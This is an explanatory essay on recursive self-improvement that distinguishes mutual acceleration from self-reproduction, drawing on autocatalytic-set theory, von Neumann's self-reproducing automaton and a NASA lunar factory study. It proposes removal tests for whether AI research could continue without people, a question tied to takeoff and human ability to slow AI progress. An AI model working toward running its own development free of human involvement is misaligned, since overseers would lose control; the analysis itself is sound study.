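# Telling self-reproducing AI improvement loops from technologies that speed each other up

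## What is in dispute when AI helps to build AI

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the usual name for a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps to produce better AI. Some writers apply the term to any AI tool that saves an AI researcher time, while others reserve it for a machine that designs and builds its own replacement with no person involved. RSI began years ago by the first definition but has not begun by the second, even though AI companies now hand much of their programming and some of their research to their own models.

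"AI helping to build AI" can describe two different structures. In mutual acceleration, technologies speed up each other's development, but the work would continue more slowly without that help. For example, better computers help engineers design better chips, which go into the next computers. In self-reproduction, a bounded system makes another that contains everything needed to do the same again, as a bacterium does when it divides in a dish of sugar and salts. Both structures contain a loop and can bring quick progress, but they differ in what happens when someone removes a part. This difference matters to anyone who may one day want to slow the process down.

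### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces new models, starts when a researcher suspects that some change to a model's design, data or training will help. Engineers write code to try the change and run experiments, usually on small models because a full-sized trial costs too much. Other staff gather and filter data. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. In post-training, developers adjust the model for particular kinds of work, for instance by giving it problems whose answers a program can check and reinforcing the text that led to right answers. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits that method with many of the past year's gains in coding and mathematics. Evaluators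 test the finished model for ability and dangerous behaviour, and the company deploys it by running it on servers where customers and its own researchers can use it. Every stage needs chips, electricity and money. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, divide computing power into three uses (training, experiments, and running the AI models that assist research) and add a loop through the wider economy, in which higher output pays for more computing power and data. The successor is the next model, together with whatever it needs to take its predecessor's place in AI R&D.

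Three terms recur in arguments about AI helping to build AI. The first is "catalyst", which means something that makes a process run, or run faster, without being used up. A whisk, for example, turns egg white into foam faster than a fork does and can be used again. An AI model that writes training code is a catalyst in the same sense, since writing the code does not consume the model.

A feedback loop exists when the output of a process comes back as its input. Salvaggio's example is a microphone that picks up the sound of its own loudspeaker, so that echoes build up into loud noise. If the volume is low enough, the loop still exists, but each echo is fainter than the last and the sound dies away.

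Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level, and takeoff speed is how quickly that transition happens. Whether takeoff will happen is a separate question from how fast it would be.

### Three meanings of one phrase

*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects terms from nearly thirty publications, dated 1965 to 2026. Most of the terms appear only once. "Recursive self-improvement" (RSI) is among the few that caught on, but its users have never agreed on a meaning. A note by two researchers at METR, the organisation where Cunningham works and which measures what AI systems can do, sorts current usage into three camps. All three agree that RSI involves feedback from what models can do to how models improve.

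The most permissive camp counts any such feedback as recursive self-improvement (RSI). METR's researchers place Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Elon Musk in this camp. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, expressed a similar view in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). He said a kind of RSI has been going on for a while, since people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

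Other writers require feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth. Exponential growth has a fixed doubling time. Savings at 5% interest, for example, double about every fourteen years, however large they are. Growth is faster than exponential when the doublings themselves get shorter, as if the bank raised the interest rate whenever the balance rose. METR's researchers count the AI researcher Nathan Lambert among these writers. Lambert's Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement* gives three conditions for RSI: the loop is closed, so that models keep improving themselves and producing more models; each generation yields a bigger improvement than the one before; and no friction builds up along the way. Lambert doubts that these conditions will hold, and expects models to become central to their own development while progress looks more linear than exponential. His definition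 uses one term for both closure and growth, but a loop can have either without the other; the microphone with the volume turned down, for example, has a closed loop and no growth.

The strictest definitions of RSI require full autonomy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in June 2026, defines RSI as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that "we are not there yet". Clark also used the term more loosely in a newsletter that month, which Cunningham quotes, setting this "maximalist" version beside a "prosaic" one, a compounding speedup in the productivity of AI laboratories.

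Even full autonomy comes in degrees. Cunningham's survey includes three milestones from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, each defined by what would happen to a sector if its humans or its AI were removed. At "adequacy", machines could just barely keep the sector producing without any humans, so a laboratory at this stage could be fully autonomous but very slow. At "parity", removing the AI would slow the sector more than removing the humans would. At "supremacy", removing the humans would speed it up.

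People who agree about everything that happens inside Anthropic can still disagree about whether RSI has arrived, because they define it differently. By May 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. For anyone who counts all feedback as RSI, that is enough to show that RSI is under way. Lambert's camp would also need to know how much that code speeds up the discovery of better methods, and whether each round adds more than the last. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that the feedback is still too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger. By Anthropic's own definition RSI has not arrived, since people still do better than Claude at choosing which problems matter and which results to trust.

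Cunningham and colleagues avoid the phrase in their technical work and distinguish two of its meanings. "R&D automatability" means that AI can make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost. "Self-sustaining acceleration" means that AI progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Under the second definition, human labour stays constant but need not be zero. Progress could therefore accelerate at a laboratory with a fixed human staff, and it could slow to a stop at one with no human staff if good ideas became too hard to find.

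### Good, Yudkowsky and Drexler

The argument that made RSI famous leaves out that second possibility. The mathematician I. J. Good published it in 1965, and Salvaggio quotes the central passage. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". This conclusion needs another premise, which the philosopher David Chalmers stated in 2010 in a passage that Cunningham reproduces: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, or if the loop has to wait for some scarce input, an explosion may not follow even though the machine can design a better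 one. Good's argument also covers only design, and someone or something still has to make the chips and supply the power.

In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, debated the same subject with the economist Robin Hanson and drew a distinction that Good had not. Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) describes a cycle as a repeatable process whose output is fed back into its input. The main example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that physicists built in Chicago in 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one split that cause another split. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. The Chicago pile reached 1.0006, and its neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994 the reaction would have faded, although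 the two piles would have looked almost identical to an onlooker.

Yudkowsky uses "recursion" in a narrower sense. A post on the blog Overcoming Bias a week later contrasts the invention of agriculture with "directly rewriting your own source code in RAM". Farming fed more full-time inventors but didn't change their brains. By contrast, an AI that finds a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories than the one it uses can install it in itself, and the changed mind then works on further improvements.

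Let y be the total progress made so far. If a researcher's ability stays fixed, y is some function of time, y = F(t). Recursion changes this to dy/dt = F(y), so the rate of progress depends on what has already accumulated. For example, a bondholder who spends the interest has cumulative earnings of y = At, which grow linearly, but if the interest is reinvested, dy/dt = Ay and the earnings grow exponentially. Yudkowsky offered such equations only to show how a loop changes the shape of growth, and did not think they could describe a real self-improving AI.

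Yudkowsky also did not think that recursion guarantees growth. An optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs into fast machine code, can process its own code, gain speed once, and never improve again. EURISKO, a program written by Douglas Lenat, could modify its own rules of thumb, including the rules for modifying rules, but its progress stalled. Yudkowsky inferred that a self-rewriting AI should either stop improving or improve very rapidly, with only an "extremely narrow" range of cases in between. A reader objected that this follows only if nothing in the process resists growth, which seems unlikely. The examples of failure are solid, but the claim that the middle range is narrow rests mostly on an extrapolation from biological evolution and human history.

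Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) answers a commenter who held that chip-making was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky guessed that if Intel's engineers had only the computers of 1998, the time between chip generations would go from eighteen months to about nineteen. But if the engineers were themselves software running on Intel's chips, six doublings in chip performance would let them work sixty-four times as fast. A reader replied that modern chips are too complex for anyone to simulate on 1998 machines, so the work would stop without new computers. Yudkowsky thought Intel would link many old machines together, at modest cost. Evidence could settle this engineering dispute, and the same kind of dispute arises over every part of AI R&D. Hanson objected more generally that growth factors can reinforce one another in a loop without any acceleration.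 Yudkowsky accepted this and answered that "recursion" had never meant accelerating growth.

In 2019 K. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether the loop needs a self-rewriting mind. Drexler observed that AI R&D is a collection of loosely coupled tasks, such as developing training algorithms, searching for better architectures, building benchmarks and designing chips. Separate AI systems can take over these tasks one at a time, and each can be a fixed piece of software that helps to build another system without altering itself. Drexler thought progress could still be fast, because every task that people still perform in AI R&D is a candidate for automation, and the loop could therefore speed up with no obvious limit. The process could produce an agent that rewrites itself, but such an agent would have no natural role in it.

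Drexler's picture fits present practice better than Yudkowsky's. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, points out that current AI systems have no special insight into their own workings, and that automated research may consist mostly of curating data, tuning settings and improving training environments, much as human researchers do. Lermen still expects a substantial speedup, but thinks the case for a very fast takeoff is weaker than it would be for an AI that understood and edited its own code. The "self" that improves was a program for Yudkowsky, but for Drexler it is a whole network of models, tools and development work, so one has to define where that network ends before asking whether it can reproduce.

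### Four questions to ask of any loop

*Is the network closed?* A network is closed, roughly, if everything it uses is either on an agreed list of outside supplies or made by the network itself. Whether AI R&D is closed depends on what the list includes. It may be closed if human judgement is on the list, but if the list has only chips, power and raw data, AI R&D is not closed while any task still needs a person.

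*Is the successor complete?* A network can make every part it needs and still fail to pass them all on to its successor. A new model is incomplete if it comes without the software that runs it or the means to train another model.

*Do gains multiply?* The dispute is over how much further gain one small gain in research ability produces, after accounting for the rising difficulty of research. This ratio corresponds to k in the Chicago pile, and gains multiply if it is above 1. A closed loop does not guarantee that they will. EURISKO had rules for changing its rules, but they stopped producing improvements.

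*How long does a generation take?* At a factor of 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,150 generations. In the pile, that took two minutes because a generation of neutrons lasted about a tenth of a second. If each generation took four months, doubling at the same factor would take almost four centuries.

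## How to test whether a network of technologies sustains itself

Research on the origin of life has produced an exact definition of a closed network and a fast way to check for one. Starting in 1971, the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman developed the idea that life began before genes, as a collection of molecules that each sped up the formation of another. No molecule had to copy itself, and the collection as a whole could persist as long as its surroundings supplied simple building blocks.

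Kauffman studied the idea with model proteins. Each protein was a chain of amino acids and had the same small chance of catalysing any given reaction. Golnik, Gatter and colleagues (2026) recount in *Bridging two theoretical frameworks of autocatalysis* that a self-sustaining chemistry becomes very likely when the chains are long enough and there are plenty of amino acids. A chain of n units can form from two shorter chains in n − 1 ways, so longer chains bring more reactions per molecule and give each molecule more chances to act as a catalyst.

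The mathematician Mike Steel formalised the idea in 2000. From 2004, he and the computer scientist Wim Hordijk developed it into the theory of reflexively autocatalytic and food-generated sets, or RAF sets, the formal name for autocatalytic sets. *Autocatalytic Networks at the Basis of Life's Origin and Organization* (Hordijk and Steel, 2018) gives two real examples: a laboratory set of nine short proteins that catalyse one another's formation from fragments, and almost the whole metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli*.

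The theory also applies outside chemistry. Steel and Hordijk (2018), in *Tractable Models of Self-Sustaining Autocatalytic Networks*, let a "reaction" be any process that combines items into new ones, with other items as catalysts. They consider economics a possible application, though a more speculative one than biology.

### Definitions

Hordijk (2023), in *A Concise and Formal Definition of RAF Sets and the RAF Algorithm*, describes a network with four lists:

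- items (X), meaning kinds of thing, such as coal or iron;
- processes (R), each of which turns some items (its inputs) into others (its outputs);
- catalysts (C), a table of pairs (x, r), where each pair means that item x can catalyse process r;
- the food set (F), which contains the items that the surroundings supply.

The next step is to work out what can be made from the food set. This means starting with the food set, finding a process whose inputs are all available, adding its outputs, and repeating until nothing new appears. Hordijk calls the result the closure of the food set. "Reachable set" is a safer name, since "closure" also refers to a network being closed.

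A process counts toward the reachable set even if its catalyst does not exist yet, because a chemical catalyst only speeds up a reaction that would happen anyway. The first few molecules form slowly without the catalyst, and later ones form quickly once it is present.

A set of processes is an autocatalytic set if it meets two conditions, with the reachable set worked out from those processes alone:

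1. *Reflexively autocatalytic*: every process has at least one catalyst in the reachable set.
2. *Food-generated*: every process has all its inputs in the reachable set.

Let R′ be the set of processes and W its reachable set. Then for every process r in R′, all inputs of r are in W, and W contains an item x such that (x, r) is in C.

A network can produce every input that its food supply lacks and still be unable to start. *Minimal autocatalytic networks* (Steel, Hordijk and Smith, 2012) gives the example of a ring of three processes. One makes p1 from p3 and some food, the next makes p2 from p1 and some food, and the last makes p3 from p2 and some food. Every input is either food or the output of another process, but none of the three can start because each needs another's output first. Chemical organisation theory, a related approach, accepts such a ring because it could keep going once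 it existed. RAF theory rejects it because it could never have formed from its food. For technologies, this distinguishes a network that can only keep running from one that people could restart from raw supplies after losing all stock.

### The algorithm

The following steps find the largest autocatalytic set in any network:

1. Begin with all the processes.
2. Work out the reachable set, using only the processes that are still on the list.
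3. Delete every process that lacks an input, or has no catalyst, in the reachable set.
4. If step 3 deleted anything, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

If any processes remain, they form an autocatalytic set that contains every other autocatalytic set in the network. If none remain, the network has no such set. There is only one largest set because combining two autocatalytic sets always produces another.

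The repetition is necessary because removing one process may also remove outputs that another process relied on. The work is still manageable. Hordijk estimates that the worst-case running time grows in proportion to the number of items times the cube of the number of processes, and that it is usually far shorter on a standard chemical model.

### Coal, iron and engines

Consider a small industrial network. Engines pump water out of the mines and blow air into the furnaces, and mechanics build the engines.

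| Process | Inputs | Output | Catalyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | coal seam | coal | engine |
| Smelting | ore, coal | iron | engine |
| Engine-building | iron | engine | mechanic |

The food set is coal seams, ore and mechanics. The seams give coal, coal and ore give iron, and iron gives an engine, so the reachable set contains all six items. This set includes the inputs and the catalyst for every process, so the algorithm deletes none of the three processes, and they form an autocatalytic set.

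Without mechanics in the food set, the algorithm deletes the whole network in two rounds. In the first round, the reachable set still includes coal, iron and engines because it is computed without regard to catalysts, but engine-building now has no catalyst, so the algorithm deletes it. In the second round, nothing makes engines, which are the only catalyst for mining and smelting. The algorithm therefore deletes both, although mechanics had no direct part in either.

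The original coal network passes the RAF test even though building the first engine requires iron and producing that iron requires an engine. RAF theory assumes that someone can mine and smelt the first batch slowly without one. Hordijk also describes a stricter kind of network, the constructively autocatalytic and food-generated (CAF) set, in which every catalyst must be available the first time a process needs it. The coal network fails the CAF test because no process can go first. It passes if we add miners and furnace workers to the food set as alternative catalysts for the early batches.

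The CAF version is better for testing whether a network could start from its food set alone when its processes cannot run at all without their equipment. Making modern computer chips is such a process, whereas people can dig coal by hand. The RAF version is better for a network that is already running, with its first machines in place.

### Why one run of the algorithm is not enough

The coal network is closed only because mechanics are in its food set. If people are in the food set, almost any productive network will pass the test. Suppose that people do all the mining, smelting and engine-building, and the finished engines stand idle in a shed. Every process has its inputs and is catalyzed by people, who are in the food set, so this network is also an autocatalytic set, even though the engines speed up nothing and there is no feedback.

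The same research group proves a general version of this point in *Minimality in Reflexive and Stoichiometric Autocatalysis* (Golnik, Gatter and colleagues, 2026). Any food-generated set of processes has infinitely many tables of catalysts that make it an autocatalytic set. The easiest way to make such a table is to list one food item as a catalyst for every process. In an economy, "people" is such an item, since people take part in nearly every process.

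Technologies that only speed each other up can form an autocatalytic set if people are in the food set, and so can a machine network that needs no people. A single run of the algorithm therefore gives the same answer for both.

### Two removal tests

To separate the two structures, the table of catalysts must show which help is necessary and which is only useful. The catalysts listed for a process are alternatives, so any one of them is enough. In an example from Golnik and colleagues, platinum, palladium or nickel can each catalyse the reaction of hydrogen with ethene, so losing one metal does no harm while another is available. Some processes need two catalysts at once, as when palladium and copper together turn ethene into acetaldehyde. The table must list such a pair as one joint entry, so that losing either metal removes the catalyst.

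Some processes can run without any catalyst. Steel and colleagues handle these by adding an imaginary item to the food set and listing it as their catalyst. The same method works for catalysts that are useful but not required. For example, if labourers with picks and pumps can mine coal without an engine, labourers go into the food set and the table lists both "engine" and "labourer" as catalysts for mining, so mining can continue without the engine, but more slowly.

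A removal test then takes one item away and runs the algorithm again. The tester has to remove the item from the food set, if it is there, and delete every process that makes it. Removing only the existing stock is not enough, because the mechanics in the coal network, for example, can build more engines even if someone smashes every existing one.

Three versions of the coal network illustrate the tests. In the original, only engines can power mining and smelting. In the second, labourers can do both jobs instead. In the third, someone has also invented a machine that builds engines unaided, and engines can supply the power to make that machine from iron.

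| Network | Without engines | Without people |
|---|---|---|
| Only engines can power mining and smelting | Everything stops | Everything stops |
| Labourers can replace engines | Mining and smelting continue | Everything stops |
| Machines can also replace people | Mining and smelting continue | Everything continues |

All three networks are closed when people are in the food set. They differ only when someone removes an item.

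For AI R&D, the corresponding tests are to remove the AI, restore it, and then remove the people. If the work would continue without AI but stop without people, the structure is mutual acceleration, in which AI is a useful catalyst and people are a required one. If the work would stop in both cases, it depends more deeply on AI, but the network still can't run by itself because it also needs people. Self-reproduction requires a network to be closed on material supplies alone, so it must be able to keep going without people. Whether such a network would also survive the loss of its AI depends on whether people could still do the work.

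Cotra's "adequacy" milestone amounts to passing the test without people. "Parity" and "supremacy" compare how much the work slows or speeds up, which the algorithm cannot measure.

Whether a technology is required or just useful also depends on how long one is prepared to wait. Hordijk and Steel compare the rates of biological reactions with and without enzymes, the proteins that catalyse them. The rates span about fifteen orders of magnitude without enzymes, but only three or four with them. A reaction that would take millions of years without its enzyme is possible in principle, but too slow to keep a cell alive. Similarly, a research task that would take a person ten thousand years by hand is possible in principle, but too slow to sustain a network of technologies. A removal test therefore needs a deadline, and any process too slow to meet it should count as stopped.

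Even with a deadline, people can disagree about what belongs in the table. For example, Yudkowsky and the reader who argued about the computers of 1998 disagreed about whether to list old computers as an alternative catalyst for chip design.

### A simulated economy

Closed sets may be common among technologies in general. Hordijk and Kauffman (2022), in *Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets in a Simple Model of Technological Evolution*, looked for them in a simulation where new goods come from combinations of older ones. Each run began with ten goods, which served as the food set. At every step the program combined existing goods, up to four at a time. A combination of i goods had a probability of 0.01^i of yielding a useful new one, so if M is the number of goods, the expected growth in one step is

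M(t+1) = M(t) + Σ 0.01^i × (number of ways to choose i goods from M(t)), for i = 1 to 4.

Growth under this rule is slow for a long time and then explosive, because the number of possible combinations rises much faster than the number of goods. Every new good added one process to the network, which used the older goods as inputs. The program made each good a catalyst for each process with a fixed probability p. A run ended once there were at least 1,000 goods, and the RAF algorithm then searched for an autocatalytic set.

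Hordijk and Kauffman tried sixteen values of p between 0.0030 and 0.0060, with 1,000 runs for each. Closed sets almost never appeared at the low end and almost always appeared at the high end. At p = 0.0044, they appeared in about half of the runs. The finished networks had about 1,250 goods on average, so at this value each good catalysed an average of about 5.5 processes. In the comparable chemical model, each molecule needs to catalyse only one or two reactions. A molecule can usually form in several ways, whereas each good in the simulated economy had exactly one recipe.

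The closed sets were usually very large. At p = 0.0044, about 330 of the 1,000 runs had one that included all or nearly all of the network, and most of the others had no closed set of meaningful size. A rough calculation suggests that the result depends on which processes lack catalysts. If a process has 5.5 catalysts on average, the chance that it has none is about 0.4%, so around five processes in a network of 1,250 would have none. The algorithm deletes little if those five make late goods that nothing else uses, but it can delete most of the network if one of them makes an early good on which hundreds of others depend.

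To measure robustness, Hordijk and Kauffman used a run with p = 0.0100, in which the closed set had grown to include nearly all of 1,144 goods. They removed one process at a time, reran the algorithm and then put the process back. Most removals made little difference, but a few reduced the set to almost nothing. These results come from only one run, and its network was well connected, with about eleven catalysts per process on average. A network with fewer substitutes would probably be more fragile.

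Hordijk and Kauffman's simulation shows that closure needs no special design. Once goods help to make one another often enough, a closed set is almost certain to exist. They conclude that the results strongly support the view of the economy as an autocatalytic set, but the simulation supports only the narrower claim, because its catalysts are random and it includes no workers or data about real technologies.

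### The objection that everything is closed

This result strengthens an obvious objection to the whole approach, which is that a test every economy passes would reveal nothing new about AI. Hordijk, Steel and Kauffman (2012), in *The Structure of Autocatalytic Sets*, had already speculated that an entire economy might be an autocatalytic set, with hammers, conveyor belts and factory machines as its catalysts. If so, economies have been closed for as long as people have used tools to make tools.

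A network is closed only relative to a stated food set, and changing the food set can change whether the network is closed. In a small chemical example from Hordijk and colleagues, the molecules are strings of 0s and 1s, and the five reactions and their catalysts stay the same while the food set changes. If the food set is 0, 1 and 10, only one reaction survives the algorithm. If 11 is added, three survive, and if 01 is added as well, all five do.

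An economy is closed when people are in the food set, but it stops sustaining itself without them, as the coal network does without its mechanics. The critic might answer that the economy produces people too, since parents raise them on food that farmers grow and teachers train them. Adding those processes does make the economy closed on sunlight, soil and ore, but the network that sustains itself is then humanity together with its tools, which nobody disputes. The removal test deletes the raising and training of people along with the people, so a network that needs people still fails the test after those processes are added.

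Adding an item to the food set cannot shrink the surviving set, because it only makes more inputs and catalysts available. An analyst can therefore start with a generous food set, remove items one at a time, and see when the network fails. This shows what the network depends on as well as whether it sustains itself.

Even with the food set stated, someone can get the answer they want by manipulating the table of catalysts. They can list people as required for a task that machines already do, or list a machine for a task it does badly. Readers should therefore ask to see both the food set and the table before accepting a result.

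### Amounts and rates

RAF theory records which items exist, but not how many there are or how fast the processes run. A network can pass even if it makes too little of something to replace what it uses. Stoichiometric autocatalysis, another theory from chemistry, counts the amounts. Blokhuis, Lacoste and Nghe (2020), in *Universal motifs and the diversity of autocatalytic systems*, explain the idea with three reactions that all turn A into B:

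- A → B has no catalyst.
- A + E → B + E has a catalyst, E, but there is no more E afterwards than before.
- A + B → 2B has B as its catalyst, and each reaction adds one B.

Only the last is autocatalytic in their sense. They set two conditions for a larger network. First, every process must have at least one input and one output among the network's own members, so that nothing is produced from outside supplies alone. Second, there must be some way of running the processes that leaves more of every member than before. If each column of a matrix S lists the net changes from one process, and a vector g gives how often each process runs, the second condition is that some g makes every entry of Sg positive.

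*Is the emergence of life and of agency expected?* contains a simple cycle that meets both conditions: A + B → 2C, C + D → 2E and E + F → 2A. With enough B, D and F from outside, one A becomes two Cs, then four Es, then eight As.

At first sight, the coal network also passes. Suppose each smelting uses one load of coal and each engine uses one load of iron. If mining runs three times, smelting twice and engine-building once, mining produces three loads of coal and smelting uses two of them. Smelting produces two loads of iron and engine-building uses one. Engine-building adds one engine, so the network ends up with one more of everything it makes.

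Golnik and colleagues prove that every RAF set that is not a CAF set is also stoichiometrically autocatalytic. Such a set always contains a loop in which some process relies on a catalyst that the set has yet to make. The process does not use up the catalyst, so the loop can always run at a surplus. The theorem does not cover networks whose catalysts are all ready when needed, such as the one where people do all the work and the engines stand idle. Only some of those networks have a net gain.

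Real engines, however, wear out with use. Suppose each run of mining or smelting wears out a fraction w of an engine. Making a new engine takes at least one run of each, so it uses up at least 2w old engines. If w is 0.1, the stock of engines can grow. If w is 0.6, each new engine uses up at least 1.2 old ones, and the stock shrinks however well people organise the work. The RAF algorithm returns the same answer in both cases, because the table lists an engine as a catalyst and does not record wear. The chips that run software also wear out, though the software itself does not.

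A net gain on paper does not guarantee growth either. In the simplest cycle that Blokhuis and colleagues discuss, a molecule goes through a series of steps and becomes two, unless it breaks down on the way. If p is the chance of completing every step, each molecule leaves 2p successors on average, which corresponds to k in the Chicago pile. The population can last only if p is above one half. In a cycle of ten steps, a 93% chance of success at each step gives p = 0.48, which is too low, while 94% gives 0.54, which is enough. Even at 94%, a population that starts from a single molecule dies out about 86% of the time, because its first few members may all break down by chance.

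These calculations count copies but don't measure whether the copies improve. A network of engines that doubles every year produces more engines of the same design. Neither theory addresses whether a gain in research ability leads to further gains.

Steel and Hordijk have extended RAF theory to cover speed by giving each process a rate that depends on which catalysts are available. They show that a computer can still find an optimal set efficiently. In principle, researchers could then use a removal test to find how much a network slows down, but they would first have to measure the rate of every process with and without each kind of help.

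The theory also leaves out how the parts fit together. Hordijk and Steel compare two dishes of glucose and salts, one with living *E. coli* and one with the same bacteria ground up into their molecules. The bacteria multiply in the first dish, and nothing happens in the second. The algorithm would give the same answer for both dishes because its lists of items, processes and catalysts would be identical.

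## What a successor must contain to be complete

Living and ground-up bacteria contain the same molecules, but only a living cell has them arranged so that they can build another cell. In the late 1940s John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped design early computers, worked out what such an arrangement needs. *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automaton* (Ferrarini, 2025) traces the project to his hope for a single theory of computers and living things, which seemed to follow opposite rules. A machine tool is more complicated than the pieces it cuts, which suggests that a machine would build only machines simpler than itself, whereas organisms have offspring as complicated as themselves and have produced more complicated ones over many generations.

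### Four components

Von Neumann pictured a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts, such as rigid bars, switches and "muscles" that contract on a signal. The machine catches these parts, which are its food set, and joins them together. Von Neumann saw that the choice of parts could make the problem trivial, as it would if the supply included whole working machines, so he settled on roughly a dozen simple kinds.

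Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe the four components of the design:

- the constructor, A, which reads the description of a machine and builds that machine from loose parts;
- the copier, B, which duplicates a description without acting on it;
- the controller, C, which runs the other two in order;
- the description, a tape with instructions for building A, B and C.

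Write φ(X) for the description of a machine X. The whole system is then A + B + C with the tape φ(A + B + C) attached, and it reproduces in three steps:

1. C starts B, which makes a second copy of the tape.
2. C starts A, which follows one copy as instructions and builds a new A + B + C.
3. C attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it.

In von Neumann's version, the constructor uses up the copy of the description that it reads. If there are only two copies, the offspring gets the remaining one and the parent can't reproduce again. With three copies, parent and offspring each end up with one.

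A complete offspring needs a description of its own, which von Neumann's design provides by using the tape twice. The tape describes the constructor, the copier and the controller. The constructor treats it as instructions for building those three components, and the copier duplicates it mark by mark without interpreting it. Because the offspring gets its tape from the copier, the tape doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on forever.

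A machine could instead inspect its own body and copy what it finds. Von Neumann doubted this would work, because probing a working machine might set its parts moving and change what the inspector was trying to record, whereas a tape stays as it is. But Freitas and Zachary (1981) mention alternative schemes by Richard Laing in which a machine has two halves, and each half examines and rebuilds the other.

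Biologists later found the same double use of a description in cells. In Freitas and Merkle's comparison, DNA is the description and the enzyme that duplicates it is the copier. The ribosomes, which build proteins from genetic instructions, are part of the constructor, and the molecules that switch genes on and off are the controller. A virus carries a description but relies on the constructor of the cell it infects. It can reproduce if its food set includes living cells, but not if the set contains only sugar and salts.

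### How offspring inherit a change

Suppose the machine has another component, D, that does some other job, and the tape describes A + B + C + D. If someone improves D without changing the tape, the offspring gets the old D, because the constructor works from the tape. If someone instead changes the tape's description of D, the offspring gets the new D and the changed tape, and so does every later generation. But a random change to the description of A, B or C usually produces offspring that cannot reproduce.

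Von Neumann considered only random changes, and his design has no mechanism for finding good ones. In nature, useful changes spread because organisms that have them leave more offspring. A system that improves itself on purpose also needs a mechanism that proposes changes to the description and tests whether they help.

### The threshold of complexity

Von Neumann concluded that a machine needs a minimum level of complexity to build machines at least as complex as itself. A machine below that level can make only simpler ones. Above it, the process of machines building machines can become explosive. By complexity he meant how difficult and involved a machine's operations are, and he admitted that he could not measure it. He used the number of parts as a crude substitute and guessed that the minimum was in the millions.

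The four-component design supports part of this claim. It shows that decline is not inevitable, because a machine can make its equal, or a more capable machine if the tape describes a better D. It doesn't show where the threshold lies. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* later formalized the claim by giving each entity a "generation rank". An offspring's rank is usually lower than its parent's, and an entity can avoid this decline if and only if its rank reaches a certain threshold. Applying this to an AI laboratory would first require a way to measure the laboratory's rank.

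Writers often call von Neumann's machine a "universal constructor". Freitas and Merkle quote a caution from Barry McMullin, who studies artificial life, that it is not obvious that a supposedly universal constructor can build itself, because which machines count as "all machines" depends heavily on the setting. For example, von Neumann's later and more detailed model replaces the floating parts with an endless grid of squares, each in one of 29 states. Ferrarini explains that the constructor in this grid can build only machines that stay inert until it sends them a starting signal, since a half-built machine that was already active could disturb the work. Von Neumann's machine can start out inert, so it is one of the machines it can build, but the same might not be true of a different machine.

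McMullin adds that self-reproduction requires far less than universality. A machine only needs to do the jobs involved in making itself. An AI system could therefore reproduce even if it were worse than people at most kinds of work. One that could write any computer program might still fail to reproduce because it lacked the chips to train a successor.

### A factory that makes most of itself

In 1980 a NASA summer study designed a factory that would land on the Moon as a 100-ton "seed" and make another 100 tons of the same machinery every year. Robots would dig up lunar soil, and the factory would refine it, make parts and assemble them. The constructor was a harder problem than the full description of the seed, which Freitas and Zachary estimated at about 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, and which would now fit on a cheap memory stick.

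The NASA report *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982) divides closure into three requirements. The factory must be able to handle matter in every way its own construction demands, supply enough energy in the right form, and command and control all the work. If it falls short on any of these, something has to come from outside.

For the parts, the designers would list everything in the factory and look for items that it could not make. They would then add machines to make those items, but the new machines would have parts of their own, some of which might also be missing from the list. Suppose that making each part requires, on average, λ further parts that are not yet on the list. A factory that starts with N parts then needs

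N + λN + λ²N + … = N / (1 − λ)

parts in all, provided that λ is below 1. A list of 1,000 parts grows to 2,000 if λ is 0.5 and to 10,000 if λ is 0.9. At 1 or above it never ends, and the factory cannot be closed. Even a complete list is not enough, because the factory must also make enough of each part and make it fast enough.

For materials, the team calculated how much lunar soil the factory must process for each kilogram of finished machinery. The soil contains about 13% iron but only 14 parts per million of copper, and the team assumed that the factory would recover 93% of each element. If a machine is 99% iron and 1% copper, eight kilograms of soil supply nearly all the iron for one kilogram of machine, but the copper requires about 750 kilograms. The factory can thus supply 99% of the machine by processing about one-hundredth of the soil needed for all of it.

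In all three of the team's estimates of what the factory would be made of, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of output were enough for more than 90% of the material. Full closure took 45 kilograms for a design with only 18 elements, and 2,984 kilograms for a mix of 84 elements based on American industry. The team estimated that the last tenth would take ten to a thousand times as much raw material. It suggested that importing 5–10% of the factory from Earth might be cheaper, and called these imports "vitamin parts". Likely candidates were microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make.

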